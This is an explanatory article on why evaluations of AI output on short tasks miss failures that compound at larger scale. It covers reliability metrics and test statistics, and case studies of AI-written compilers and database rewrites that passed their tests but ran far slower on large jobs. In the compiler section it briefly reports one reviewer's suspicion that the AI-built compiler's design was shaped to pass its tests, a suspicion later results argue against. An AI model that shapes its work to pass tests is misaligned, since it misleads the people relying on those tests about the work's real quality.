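# Why evaluations of AI output miss failures that compound at scale

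## What it means for a failure to compound

A compounding failure is a defect whose harm or probability grows faster than the size of the task, so small cases understate it. Such defects are too slight to notice on a short task but ruinous on a long one, while other defects do proportionally the same damage to a task of any size. Developers judge artificial intelligence systems mostly by counting successes on short tasks, but the systems increasingly do long work, such as writing whole programs, operating other software for hours, and carrying out calculations in which each line depends on the one before.

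Size here means the number of steps, where a step is one unit of work such as a calculation, a file edit or a call to an outside tool. Depth is the number of steps, nested levels or successive extensions in a task that build on one another.

### The usual evaluation

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the common terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks published so that developers can compare systems on equal terms.

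For code, the grader is normally a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests agents (AI systems that act through many rounds of tool use) on real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Speed affects the score only if a test measures it or times out.

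An evaluation's headline result is an average, usually from one attempt per task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this average cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same overall rate. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to run each task several times. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate several candidates and keep the one that works. The two measures can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate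 of pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 96%.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single run, but only about 25% of them in all of eight runs. If it had the same 61% chance of completing every task, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61^8) of them in all eight. The model was evidently almost certain to complete some tasks and poor at others, which the 61% average doesn't show. Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released up to mid-2026, five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

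Repeating a task is still different from lengthening it. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out, the tasks in τ-bench take only minutes, and running a short task eight times shows how much the agent varies but not how a defect affects a longer task.

### Four relations between a defect and size

A constant slowdown can waste many hours, but it does not compound. Suppose a program takes four times as long as it should over each operation, perhaps because its author chose a slow programming language. It will be four times slower whether a loop runs ten operations or ten million. The wasted time grows in proportion to the job, so anyone who times the small loop carefully has the right ratio for the large one.

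A failure compounds when it branches. A function in the University of Washington's *CSE 341, Winter 2008, Lecture 3 Summary* finds the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest, which it finds by calling itself on the shorter list. If the rest holds the larger number, the function calls itself again to recompute the value it just found and discarded. When this happens at every level, there are 2^d calls at nesting level d, which is 8 at level 3 and about a billion at level 30. The function always returns the correct answer, but it makes over a billion calls to find the largest number in the list from 1 up to 30.

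A tester who tries lists of five numbers will see at most 31 calls, far too few to cause a noticeable delay. The same 30 numbers in descending order need only 30 calls, because the first number is always the largest and the second call never happens. A tester who used only descending lists would therefore find nothing wrong at any length. Storing the result of the first call and reusing it fixes the problem.

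Faster machines barely help against this kind of growth. In the lecture slides for their computer science textbook, Sedgewick and Wayne use the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) by calling itself twice. A VAX-11 computer from the 1970s takes about a minute to compute the 30th number. A recent laptop, 10,000 times as fast, takes about a minute for the 50th and about three years for the 80th. A version of the function that stores the values it has already computed returns the 80th instantly.

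A wrong growth rate is similar to branching but milder, and probably more common. The growth rate of a program is how its running time rises with the size n of its input. Princeton University's *4.1 Analysis of Algorithms* explains that the running time of many programs is close to c × f(n), where c is a constant and f(n) is a simple function such as n, n log n or n^2. Programmers write growth rates in big-O notation. A running time is O(n^2) if, beyond some input size, it never exceeds a fixed multiple of n^2. Strictly, this is an upper limit, but in everyday use people mean the actual rate. The notation omits c because c doesn't affect the factor by which the time grows when n doubles. Doubling n multiplies an n^2 running time by four and an n log n running time by slightly more than two.

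One program finds duplicates in a list of names by comparing every name with every other, which is O(n^2). Another sorts the list first, so that duplicates end up side by side, which is O(n log n). At 100 million comparisons a second, the first program takes about 0.005 seconds on a thousand names and the second about 0.0001 seconds, a difference no user could notice. On a million names, the first takes 83 minutes and the second 0.2 seconds.

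The program that scales worse can even be faster on small inputs. In one of the Princeton exercises, one program takes n^2 seconds and another takes 100 n log₂ n seconds. The n^2 program is faster until n reaches about 1,000. It is more than six times faster at n = 100, but 500 times slower at n = 1,000,000.

Most benchmarks for the speed of AI-written code compare it with a fast human solution to the same problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving such code, reports that the generated programs are generally slower. But a ratio measured at one input size doesn't show whether the slowdown is a constant factor or grows with the input, which would be much more worrying. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) also suggests that the inputs supplied with these benchmarks may be too easy to reveal meaningful differences in running time. One exception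 is DynaCode, which scales up inputs to expose inefficiencies that small test cases hide, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

The remaining relation is repeated risk, in which an AI system working through a long task can go wrong at each step. The step accuracy, p, is the probability of doing a single step correctly. If p is the same for every step, the steps are independent, and the system never repairs a mistake, then the probability of completing n steps without error is p^n. A step accuracy of 0.99 gives a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without error, 37% for 100 steps and about 4 in 100,000 for 1,000 steps. With a step accuracy of 0.999, the chance for 1,000 steps is 37%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

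Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call its assumptions illustrative. In their experiments, step accuracy fell as the task went on, and they allow that models may also correct their mistakes. So p^n is a baseline, and real systems can do worse or better than it. Pass^k for a single task uses the same arithmetic, with k separate runs in place of the steps of one run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and therefore passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time.

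Calling repeated risk a compounding failure needs some qualification. The probability of failing, 1 − p^n, rises almost in proportion to n at first and then flattens out towards 100%, so it never grows faster than the task. But someone who starts again from the beginning until one run comes out clean needs 1/p^n runs on average, which grows exponentially with n.

The four relations can share a table if each entry is the work the defective version takes divided by the work a sound version takes. The branching row uses the list function on ascending numbers, and the last row gives the average number of runs needed to get a clean run.

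| Defect | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slowdown | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Branching: two calls per level instead of one | 102 | 36 million | about 10^28 | about 10^298 |
| Growth rate: n^2 instead of n log₂ n | 3 | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Repeated risk, step accuracy 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 23,000 |

At n = 10, the constant slowdown looks worse than the wrong growth rate and much worse than the repeated risk. An evaluator who had tested only at that size and could fix only one of the three would wrongly choose the slowdown.

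### What a clean record on small tests proves

Even if all the small tests pass, the error rate may be above zero. Surgeons face the same uncertainty when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), a reminder for colleagues who were reporting complication rates of zero, uses the rule of three to estimate how high the rate could be. If there are no failures in m trials, and m is above 30 or so, the failure rate could still be up to about 3/m, with 95% confidence.

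The derivation is short. If each trial fails with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all m succeed is (1 − e)^m. The upper limit is the value of e at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is close to 3/m. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which also works for small samples. Replacing 0.05 with another number gives the result for other levels of confidence. The paper also uses the formula for planning, by fixing the rate to rule out and solving for the number of clean trials. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials.

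If an AI system passes 300 tests of one step each without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its error rate per step is about 3/300, or 1%. A system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, but it would make at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks. In general, after m such tests without a failure, the lowest success rate over n steps that can't be ruled out at the same confidence level is 0.05^(n/m), which is 5% when n equals m.

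These are worst cases and are easy to misuse. Three hundred clean tests are equally compatible with a system that never errs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that a 95% upper bound chosen to be conservative may backfire when used in further predictions, and an estimate of success over 100 steps is a further prediction. They would rather have the analyst state what is already known about the likely rate and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. For the 300 tests alone, that range runs from 37% to 100% success over 100 steps, so the tests don't show that the system is bad at long tasks and leave its reliability on them almost entirely open.

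Everyday evaluations are often even smaller. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, which is reasonable because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small sample can catch. But an agent that passes all 50 tasks could still have a failure rate of about 6%.

This all assumes that the tests resemble the work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions, and the rule of three relies on the same assumption. The assumption is sound for repeated risk if the steps in the tests are like the steps in the long task. It fails for branching and for wrong growth rates, because the sample contains none of the large inputs in the population that matters. The list function above quickly returns the right answer on every list of five numbers. Passing a million such tests would lower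 the statistical limit on its failure rate to three in a million, but that limit wouldn't apply to a list of thirty. AI-written programs, including a compiler and a database, have passed their tests and then failed on larger jobs.

### Four views of what testing can do

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about the remedy. Some think small tests are enough if they are numerous and vary widely, because most defects show up in some small case. Others think evaluators can measure how success falls off over short tasks and extrapolate to long ones. A third group thinks joining tasks creates failures that none of the parts contains, so only tests at full depth will reveal them. A fourth group proposes small checks with a mathematical proof that, if the checks pass, the large result is right or very probably right.

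## AI-written programs that passed their tests and failed on larger jobs

Early in 2026, AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It passed almost all its tests, but when a blogger used it to build the database program SQLite, a benchmark that should take ten seconds took over two hours. A month later, another blogger reported that an AI-written copy of SQLite looked up rows about 20,000 times more slowly than the original. The tests for both programs checked for correct answers and did not reveal these slowdowns.

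### Building Claude's C Compiler

Claude's C Compiler, or CCC, translates programs written in C. Nicholas Carlini ran the project at Anthropic and describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He set 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, to work on a shared codebase. Each agent repeatedly picked a task, claimed it with a small text file so that no other agent would take it, did the work and merged the result with everyone else's. In two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust without internet access, for just under $20,000.

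Nobody supervised the agents, so they could judge their progress only by the tests. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests because Claude would "solve the wrong problem" if one was faulty.

The tests got larger as the project went on. The agents began with collections of small programs, including the torture test suite of GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux, and reached a 99% pass rate. Each agent then tried to compile a different open-source project, such as SQLite or the language Lua. The last job was the Linux kernel, where all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files compiled with CCC, and switching more of them back to GCC narrowed it down. Even after every file worked on its own, he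 had to look for pairs of files that failed together.

These tests checked whether a compiled program worked, but none that Carlini describes limited how long it could take to run. He assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient, and he warns that the code is still slower than what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. The project's README, *claudes c compiler*, lists the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL among the programs that compile with CCC and pass their test suites, including all 237 PostgreSQL regression tests.

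Outsiders who tried small programs had little reason to worry about speed either. In *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*, a blogger used both compilers on short programs that tested memory layout, decimal arithmetic, macros and other features of C. CCC's versions printed the same output as GCC's in nearly every test. The most worrying result was that CCC accepted four of six deliberately faulty programs without a warning.

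### The SQLite benchmark

In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), published on 8 February, another blogger gave CCC two much larger jobs. One was the Linux kernel. CCC compiled all 2,844 of its C files without an error, but the linker, which joins compiled files into a single program, reported about 40,000 undefined references and produced no kernel. CCC had written faulty entries in the tables that the linker relies on, and these caused no trouble until the files had to fit together. (Carlini reports a kernel that boots, but he used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration.)

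The other job was SQLite, which is written in C and comes as one large file. The blogger built it with each compiler and ran the same 42 operations on both versions, with 100,000 rows in the main table and 10,000 in a second one. GCC's version, with optimisation off, finished in 10.3 seconds. CCC's version took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long. The blogger reports that the query results matched and that nothing crashed.

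The slowdown varied enormously between operations:

| Operation | GCC, unoptimised (seconds) | CCC (seconds) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 0.051 | 0.057 | 1.1 |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 | 0.113 | 1.7 |
| Group rows and sort the groups | 1.218 | 8.39 | 6.9 |
| Update the rows that meet a condition | 0.016 | 1.31 | 82 |
| Join two tables and count the matches | 0.003 | 1.06 | 354 |
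| Find rows whose value is in the second table (IN) | 0.020 | 15.5 | 777 |
| Join two tables and group the result | 0.002 | 52.5 | 26,235 |
| Find rows whose value is not in the second table (NOT IN) | 0.047 | 7,432 | 158,129 |

The NOT IN query accounts for about 99% of the time. Without it, CCC's version would have been roughly nine times slower than GCC's overall, and also removing the next two slowest queries in CCC's version would have left it about twice as slow. An evaluator who picked five of the 42 operations at random would miss all three queries about two times in three, and would then probably conclude that CCC produces somewhat slow but usable code.

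The blogger had tried to keep such queries out of the benchmark. The design notes mention replacing correlated subqueries because their running time grows with the square of the table size. The blogger kept NOT IN queries, presumably because they normally run fast.

### Why a constant slowdown can't explain it

The blogger attributes the slowdown partly to how CCC uses registers, the few very fast storage slots inside a processor. A good compiler keeps the values a program is using in registers, but CCC copies nearly every value out to memory and back. In a small test program with 32 variables, this made CCC's code 4.2 times slower than unoptimised GCC's. CCC's version of SQLite is also almost three times the size, so less of it fits in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. The blogger puts the resulting slowdown at a further two or three times. The NOT IN query compares each of 100,000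 rows with each of 10,000, which makes a billion iterations. The blogger concludes that these penalties, "combined over a billion iterations", add up to the 158,000-fold slowdown.

That doesn't follow, because even if every iteration ran 12 times slower, the whole query should take only 12 times as long. Two programmers, stlee42 and teraflop, made this objection within hours in *Claude's C Compiler vs. GCC*, a Hacker News discussion of the benchmark.

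Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested the compiler (CCC) on a simulated Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The simulation ran for 47 million steps, which took 7.5 billion processor instructions when compiled with CCC. If small penalties compounded over iterations, they should have done so here, but CCC's version was 2.76 times slower than the one GCC compiled with optimisation on, and slightly faster than the one GCC compiled with optimisation off.

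Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, covers eight much heavier programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks. The versions compiled by CCC lost somewhat over 70% of their performance on average, running three to four times slower. One of them kept crashing on an Arm processor. Even on these long jobs, the slowdown was nowhere near a thousandfold.

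GCC's time on the NOT IN query is the best evidence that something else went wrong. A billion iterations in 0.047 seconds would be 47 picoseconds each. A single cycle of a 4-gigahertz processor takes 250 picoseconds, and comparing two database rows takes many cycles, so GCC's version must have done far less work.

The most likely shortcut is an indexed lookup. SQLite can run the subquery once, store its 10,000 values in a sorted index, and look up each of the 100,000 rows there. Each lookup takes about 14 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining range. That makes about 1.4 million comparisons, or 34 nanoseconds each at GCC's speed, which is plausible. This is an inference from the timings, since the benchmark doesn't include the method that either version used.

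CCC's version took 15.5 seconds to run the IN query, or 15.5 nanoseconds per comparison if it made a billion comparisons. That is about right for a version that has no index and reads the whole second table for every row. By the same count, the NOT IN query took 7.4 microseconds per comparison, or about 30,000 processor cycles. That is too long for a single comparison, so CCC's version was probably repeating some larger piece of work for each row. The blogger's explanation of a billion iterations therefore gives too many for GCC's version and too few to account for CCC's time on the NOT IN query.

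Two versions of SQLite compiled from the same source code could do different amounts of work if CCC mistranslated a calculation in the query planner, the part of SQLite that chooses how to carry out each statement. According to SQLite's documentation, there may be dozens, hundreds or even thousands of ways to carry out one statement, and the planner picks the one it expects to take the least work. With a mistranslated calculation, it could choose a very inefficient method and still return the right rows. A Hacker News commenter, teraflop, suspected this kind of mistranslation, but the early discussion didn't settle the cause. The commenter also noticed that the benchmark script didn't seem to check the results, and wanted to see SQLite's own extensive tests run on CCC's version.

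CCC did mistranslate programs. *claude c compiler* (Regehr, 2026) describes testing it with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group that generate random C programs. In an earlier trial by someone else, CCC silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr traced 11 separate bugs, many of which confused signed numbers with unsigned ones or 32-bit numbers with 64-bit ones. Such bugs can reverse the result of a comparison, and a planner works by comparing estimates of how much work each method would take. Regehr doesn't connect any of the bugs to SQLite, so they only make a mistranslated planner plausible. Someone could check by running SQLite's EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN command, which prints the chosen method, in both versions.

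Random tests like Regehr's would miss the slow query because they compare what two versions of a program print, and an inefficient version that reaches the right answer prints the same thing as an efficient one.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, thought some of CCC's design choices looked like attempts to pass the tests. In his review for Modular, he doubted that the compiler would do well on programs unlike them. Regehr took that possibility seriously, but his results suggest otherwise. After OpenAI's Codex had fixed the 11 bugs, about 200,000 random programs from each tool revealed no more mistranslations. The design was general enough to repair, at least for the parts of C that those tools cover.

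If the NOT IN query's running time is proportional to the number of row pairs, the query would take less than a millisecond with ten rows in each table. A test suite could run thousands of queries of that size without anyone noticing a delay.

### The Rust rewrite of SQLite

The other program is a language model's rewrite of SQLite in Rust. A March 2026 post on the KatanaQuant blog reported that the rewrite took 20,171 times as long as SQLite to find rows by their primary key, the column that identifies each row. Finding rows this way is one of the most basic things a database does. gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), a summary of the post, describes the two bugs behind the worst results.

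The first was in the planner. SQLite stores a table's rows in a B-tree, a branching structure sorted by row number. If a column called id is declared INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, SQLite uses its values as the row numbers. A query for id 50 can therefore go straight down the tree, and in a table of 100 rows it reaches the row in about seven steps.

The planner can take this route only if it treats id as the row number. In SQLite, a short check in where.c does this and turns the query into an instruction to seek a row number. The rewrite's planner didn't treat an ordinary primary key as the row number, so it read the whole table for each of these queries even though it had a working tree. The answers were still correct because reading the whole table always reached the right row.

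In the benchmark, 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows should have taken about 700 steps and instead took 10,000. According to gu-log, the post describes this as consistent with a slowdown of about 20,000 times. But 10,000 steps are only about 14 times as many as 700, so the suggested cause, as with CCC, is real but far too small to explain the slowdown. The remaining factor of about 1,400 most likely comes from extra work that the rewrite does on every query or every row.

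The two parts of the slowdown behave differently as a table grows. The missing check slows a query by a factor of 14 with 100 rows, but with a million rows it would slow it by a factor of about 50,000, because a full scan takes a million steps and a tree search only about 20. Any fixed overhead per query stays the same. So the overhead may be the less serious problem in a large database, even though it accounts for most of the slowdown at 100 rows.

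The second bug made inserting rows 1,857 times slower. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. A program can open a transaction, insert a thousand rows and save them to disk together. Otherwise, each insert is its own transaction, and the rewrite waited for the disk after every one. SQLite also treats a lone insert as its own transaction, so the waiting may not explain the whole difference. This bug slows every insert by a similar amount, so unlike the full scan, it doesn't get proportionally worse as the job grows.

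The rewrite's failure was easier to find than CCC's, because comparing its speed with SQLite's on a hundred rows was enough to expose it. Its tests missed the problem because they checked the answers but didn't time them. Even a timed test of CCC's NOT IN query might have missed the problem on small tables.

### The same mistake in SQLite itself

gu-log takes the missing check as a sign of what language models can't learn from documentation, and supposes that SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, added it some 20 years ago after measuring a real workload. Experience does help, but SQLite's experienced developers have made similar mistakes. Grunthos (2023), in *Poor optimization for query after 3.38.5*, reported a query that took a few seconds in one version of SQLite and hours in the next, apparently because the planner had switched to a worse method. Planner changes can also produce wrong answers.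 In SQLite User Forum's *Potential query optimiser bug* (2026), Hipp thanked a user for finding the eighth bug to come from a single optimisation, and added: "Optimization is hard".

The closest parallel to the AI-written programs is a SQLite bug that Hipp, who signs himself drh, recorded in "O(N*N) behavior where it should be O(N)" (drh, 2016). A query's running time rose with the square of the table size when it should have risen in proportion to it. The query counted the rows of one table whose key appeared in a second table. SQLite should have read the second table only once, before starting on the first. It did read it then, but it also read it again for every row of the first.

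A redundant UNIQUE in the table definition triggered the bug. The key column was already declared INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, which makes it unique. Adding UNIQUE made SQLite build a second index on the column, which caused the planner to err. Without the extra word, the bug would not have occurred, however large the table.

CCC's version of SQLite may have done something similar on the NOT IN query, rebuilding the index for every row of the main table. It spent 74 milliseconds on each row. At the speed it inserted rows elsewhere in the benchmark, writing out 10,000 values again would take about 11 milliseconds, and sorting them into an index would take longer. Rebuilding is therefore a reasonable guess, though only the query plan could confirm it.

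The 2016 bug entered SQLite on 16 March, in a change that became part of version 3.12.0. A change on 26 July removed the slowdown from the development version, but the released version still had it in September, when a user, Takasumi Iwamoto, reported it on the mailing list. SQLite's own tests had missed it for six months. Hipp rated the bug severe and opened a bug report despite the July change, so that the developers could study the cause and improve the tests. Within an hour he had found a related query that made the development version fail an internal check, and the developers fixed the underlying fault the same day.

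## The view that enough small tests will find the defects

The SQLite bug of 2016 affected tables of every size. Even with two rows in the first table, SQLite read the second table more often than it needed to, so a tester who tried that odd table definition and counted the reads would have caught it. People who favour small tests think most defects are like this. In their view, a large job usually fails because it includes an unusual combination of circumstances that nobody had tried, and a tester can recreate that combination in a small test.

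### The small scope hypothesis

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this idea the small scope hypothesis: most bugs have a small counterexample, a small case in which the program or design does the wrong thing. He proposes checking every case up to some size, including the odd ones that a person writing tests by hand would never think of. He doesn't claim that a handful of small tests is enough.

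His tool Alloy does this for software designs. The designer describes the objects in the design and the rules they follow, states a property that should always hold, and sets a scope, the largest number of objects of each type to consider. With a scope of 5, Alloy covers every arrangement of up to five machines, five messages and so on. If the design records which machines can send to which, five machines have 25 possible links, counting links from a machine to itself. Each link is present or absent, so there are 2^25 possible arrangements, or about 34 million. A design with five such relations has 2^125 possible states, about 4 × 10^37.

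Alloy turns the design and the property into a single logical formula, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible link, and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver can usually find an arrangement that breaks the property, or show that none exists within the scope, after examining a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford used Alloy to check five web security mechanisms. They confirmed two known vulnerabilities and discovered three new ones, all within two minutes and a scope of 8. Pamela Zave of AT&T used Alloy to check Chord, a protocol for storing data across many computers. Chord's designers had offered its simplicity as a reason to trust it, but Zave showed that the protocol was incorrect.

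The hypothesis cannot be proved in general. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether passing all tests up to a given size makes a program correct, even for a very simple class of logic programs. Narrower guarantees exist. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, sketches a theorem that gives certain formulas a threshold scope. If such a formula has no counterexample at the threshold, it has none at any size.

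### Seeded faults and real failures

Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis experimentally in 2002, and *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, gives a fuller account. The researchers took ten Java data structures, such as search trees and linked lists, and used a tool to make between 205 and 297 altered versions of each. Each alteration was a small mistake of the kind programmers make, such as writing "left" for "right" or < for <=. A second tool, Korat, generated every valid structure up to a chosen size, and the researchers compared the output of each altered version with the original's. Testing the removal of an element from a search tree of up to three nodes takes only 45 tests. At size seven, testing both adding and removing takes 41,300, which Korat generated in under ten seconds.

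At the largest sizes reported, five or seven depending on the structure, the tests caught over 90% of the altered versions for eight of the ten structures and just under 90% for the other two. Some of the versions they missed weren't faulty, because the alteration didn't change the program's behaviour. When the researchers replaced all the tests up to a certain size with an equal number drawn at random from a range one size larger, the random set caught fewer altered versions for five structures and more for only two.

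One of the faults can be found with a search tree of five nodes, but not with a smaller one. The method that removes an element from the tree has a loop that walks down the right-hand branches, and in one altered version the loop returns to its starting point on every pass. In trees of up to four nodes, the loop never runs more than once, so the alteration has no effect. With five nodes, it sometimes has to run twice, and the altered version then never stops. Tests on four-node trees already run every line of the method, so a tester who relied on line coverage would have stopped there and missed the fault.

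Deliberately planted errors may be easier to catch than the faults that survive into finished software. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) instead examines real failures in five widely used distributed systems, which spread storage or calculation over many machines, called nodes. It samples 198 failures at random from those that users had reported and developers had rated as serious. The failures typically occurred on large clusters, but two nodes are enough to reproduce 84% of them, and three are enough for 98%. A unit test, a short automated test of one part of a program, can reproduce 77% of them.

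One of these failures affected HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of each block of data on several machines. Suppose only one storage machine is running, and a user uploads a block and then adds data to it. When a second machine joins, HDFS instructs the first to send it the old version of the block, which the first machine no longer has. The transfer fails, and the block never gets its second copy. Each event is routine, and developers had surely tested each one alone. Across the whole sample, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three.

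Some failures appeared only in systems that had been running for a long time, but often the long run mattered only because it led to some rare event. For example, HBase, one of the databases in the study, splits a table in two when the table grows past a certain size, and a tester can force the split on a small table. Similarly, Alquraan (2018) reports that three nodes are enough to reproduce most failures that occur when machines lose contact with one another.

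Yuan's sample is biased towards small tests. It came from reports that developers had confirmed and resolved, so it probably leaves out many failures that nobody could reproduce.

Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, count how many separate conditions have to coincide before a fault appears. Kuhn (2012) gives the example of a device that fails only when its altitude adjustment is 0 and its flow rate is below 2.2 litres per minute, both at once. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), earlier studies had concluded that testing every pair of settings could identify between 50% and 97% of faults. Across thousands of failure reports, the largest number of interacting variables was six, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*.

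This matters because a few tests can cover every pair of settings. A program with 20 on-off settings has over a million possible configurations, but each test covers one combination for all 190 pairs, and eight well-chosen tests cover all four combinations of every pair. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, conclude that if no fault needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing all combinations of n conditions is effectively exhaustive, provided that the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. In distributed systems it often does. The order of events was important in about two thirds of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

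### More tests for AI-written code

On this view, AI-written code needs more and better tests, but the tasks can stay small. The first large effort to add such tests was EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It extended HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python exercises, which averaged fewer than ten tests per exercise. Liu's team asked ChatGPT for inputs likely to expose bugs, generated many more by altering those automatically, and compared each program's results with those of a correct solution. With about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

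HumanEval is now far too easy for the leading models, and later projects add tests to larger tasks. UTBoost (2025), by Boxi Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong solutions that had passed. The corrections affected 24% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The extra tests in both projects check only whether the code gives the right result, so they would not have caught the slowdowns in the AI-written compiler and the Rust copy of SQLite.

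The best recent support for this view comes from very large rewrites in which existing tests guided AI agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and moved it from the language Zig to Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.) According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude working in parallel translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of every change. None of the translated code compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. The whole port took 11 days.

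Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), came to trust a large amount of code that no person had read in full, partly because of the adversarial reviews and partly because of the test suite, which makes a million individual checks. He hadn't expected the port to work until a high proportion of the tests began to pass. The port cost $165,000, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version since June 2026.

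Another example besides Bun is a Rust rewrite of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Chacon writes on the GitButler blog that the Git project's own suite of over 42,000 tests guided the rewrite.

Bun's port had an advantage that many AI-written programs lack. Sumner was struck by how closely the new Rust code matched the original Zig. A close translation keeps the original's loops and data structures, so it mostly keeps the original's growth rates too. The tests then mainly have to catch translation errors, most of which produce wrong answers. The Rust copy of SQLite, by contrast, departed from the original in its query planner.

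### Failures that appear only in large clusters

*Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) describes 38 faults whose symptoms typically appear in large clusters but not in small or medium ones. The faults came from seven distributed systems, including four of the five that Yuan and colleagues had studied. In 47% of them, a calculation took longer as the cluster grew. In the rest, the system ran operations one after another, which the developers hadn't expected, so the total time rose with the number of nodes.

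Cassandra, a database that runs on many equal nodes, had the same trouble several times. Its nodes constantly exchange messages, called gossip, to track which nodes are running. When a node joins or leaves, the others recalculate which node holds which data. In one version, the time for this calculation grew slightly faster than the cube of the number of nodes. A customer could go from 50 nodes to 100 smoothly, but going from 200 to 400 delayed the gossip for so long that nodes marked working neighbours as dead, and users couldn't reach some of their data.

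The developers reduced the calculation's growth from roughly N^3 to N^2, where N is the number of nodes. They soon added a feature that divided each machine into many virtual nodes, 256 for example, which multiplied N by that number and undid the benefit of the fix. They redesigned the calculation, but about a year later another change made it lock data that the gossip also needed, and nodes began to declare each other dead again. Then a customer started more than 500 nodes at once, which triggered a different calculation, also with N^2 growth. When Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues reproduced three of these bugs on clusters of 32 to 256 nodes, two caused no visible trouble at 128 nodes.

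These results are compatible with Yuan's. Only one of Yuan's 198 failures needed a large cluster. It occurred in Redis, another database, which hung when more than about 1,024 clients connected at once. At that rate, about 87 of the 17,216 failures users had reported in the five systems would have needed a large cluster. A random sample of 198 will contain very few faults this rare, whereas Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues went looking for them.

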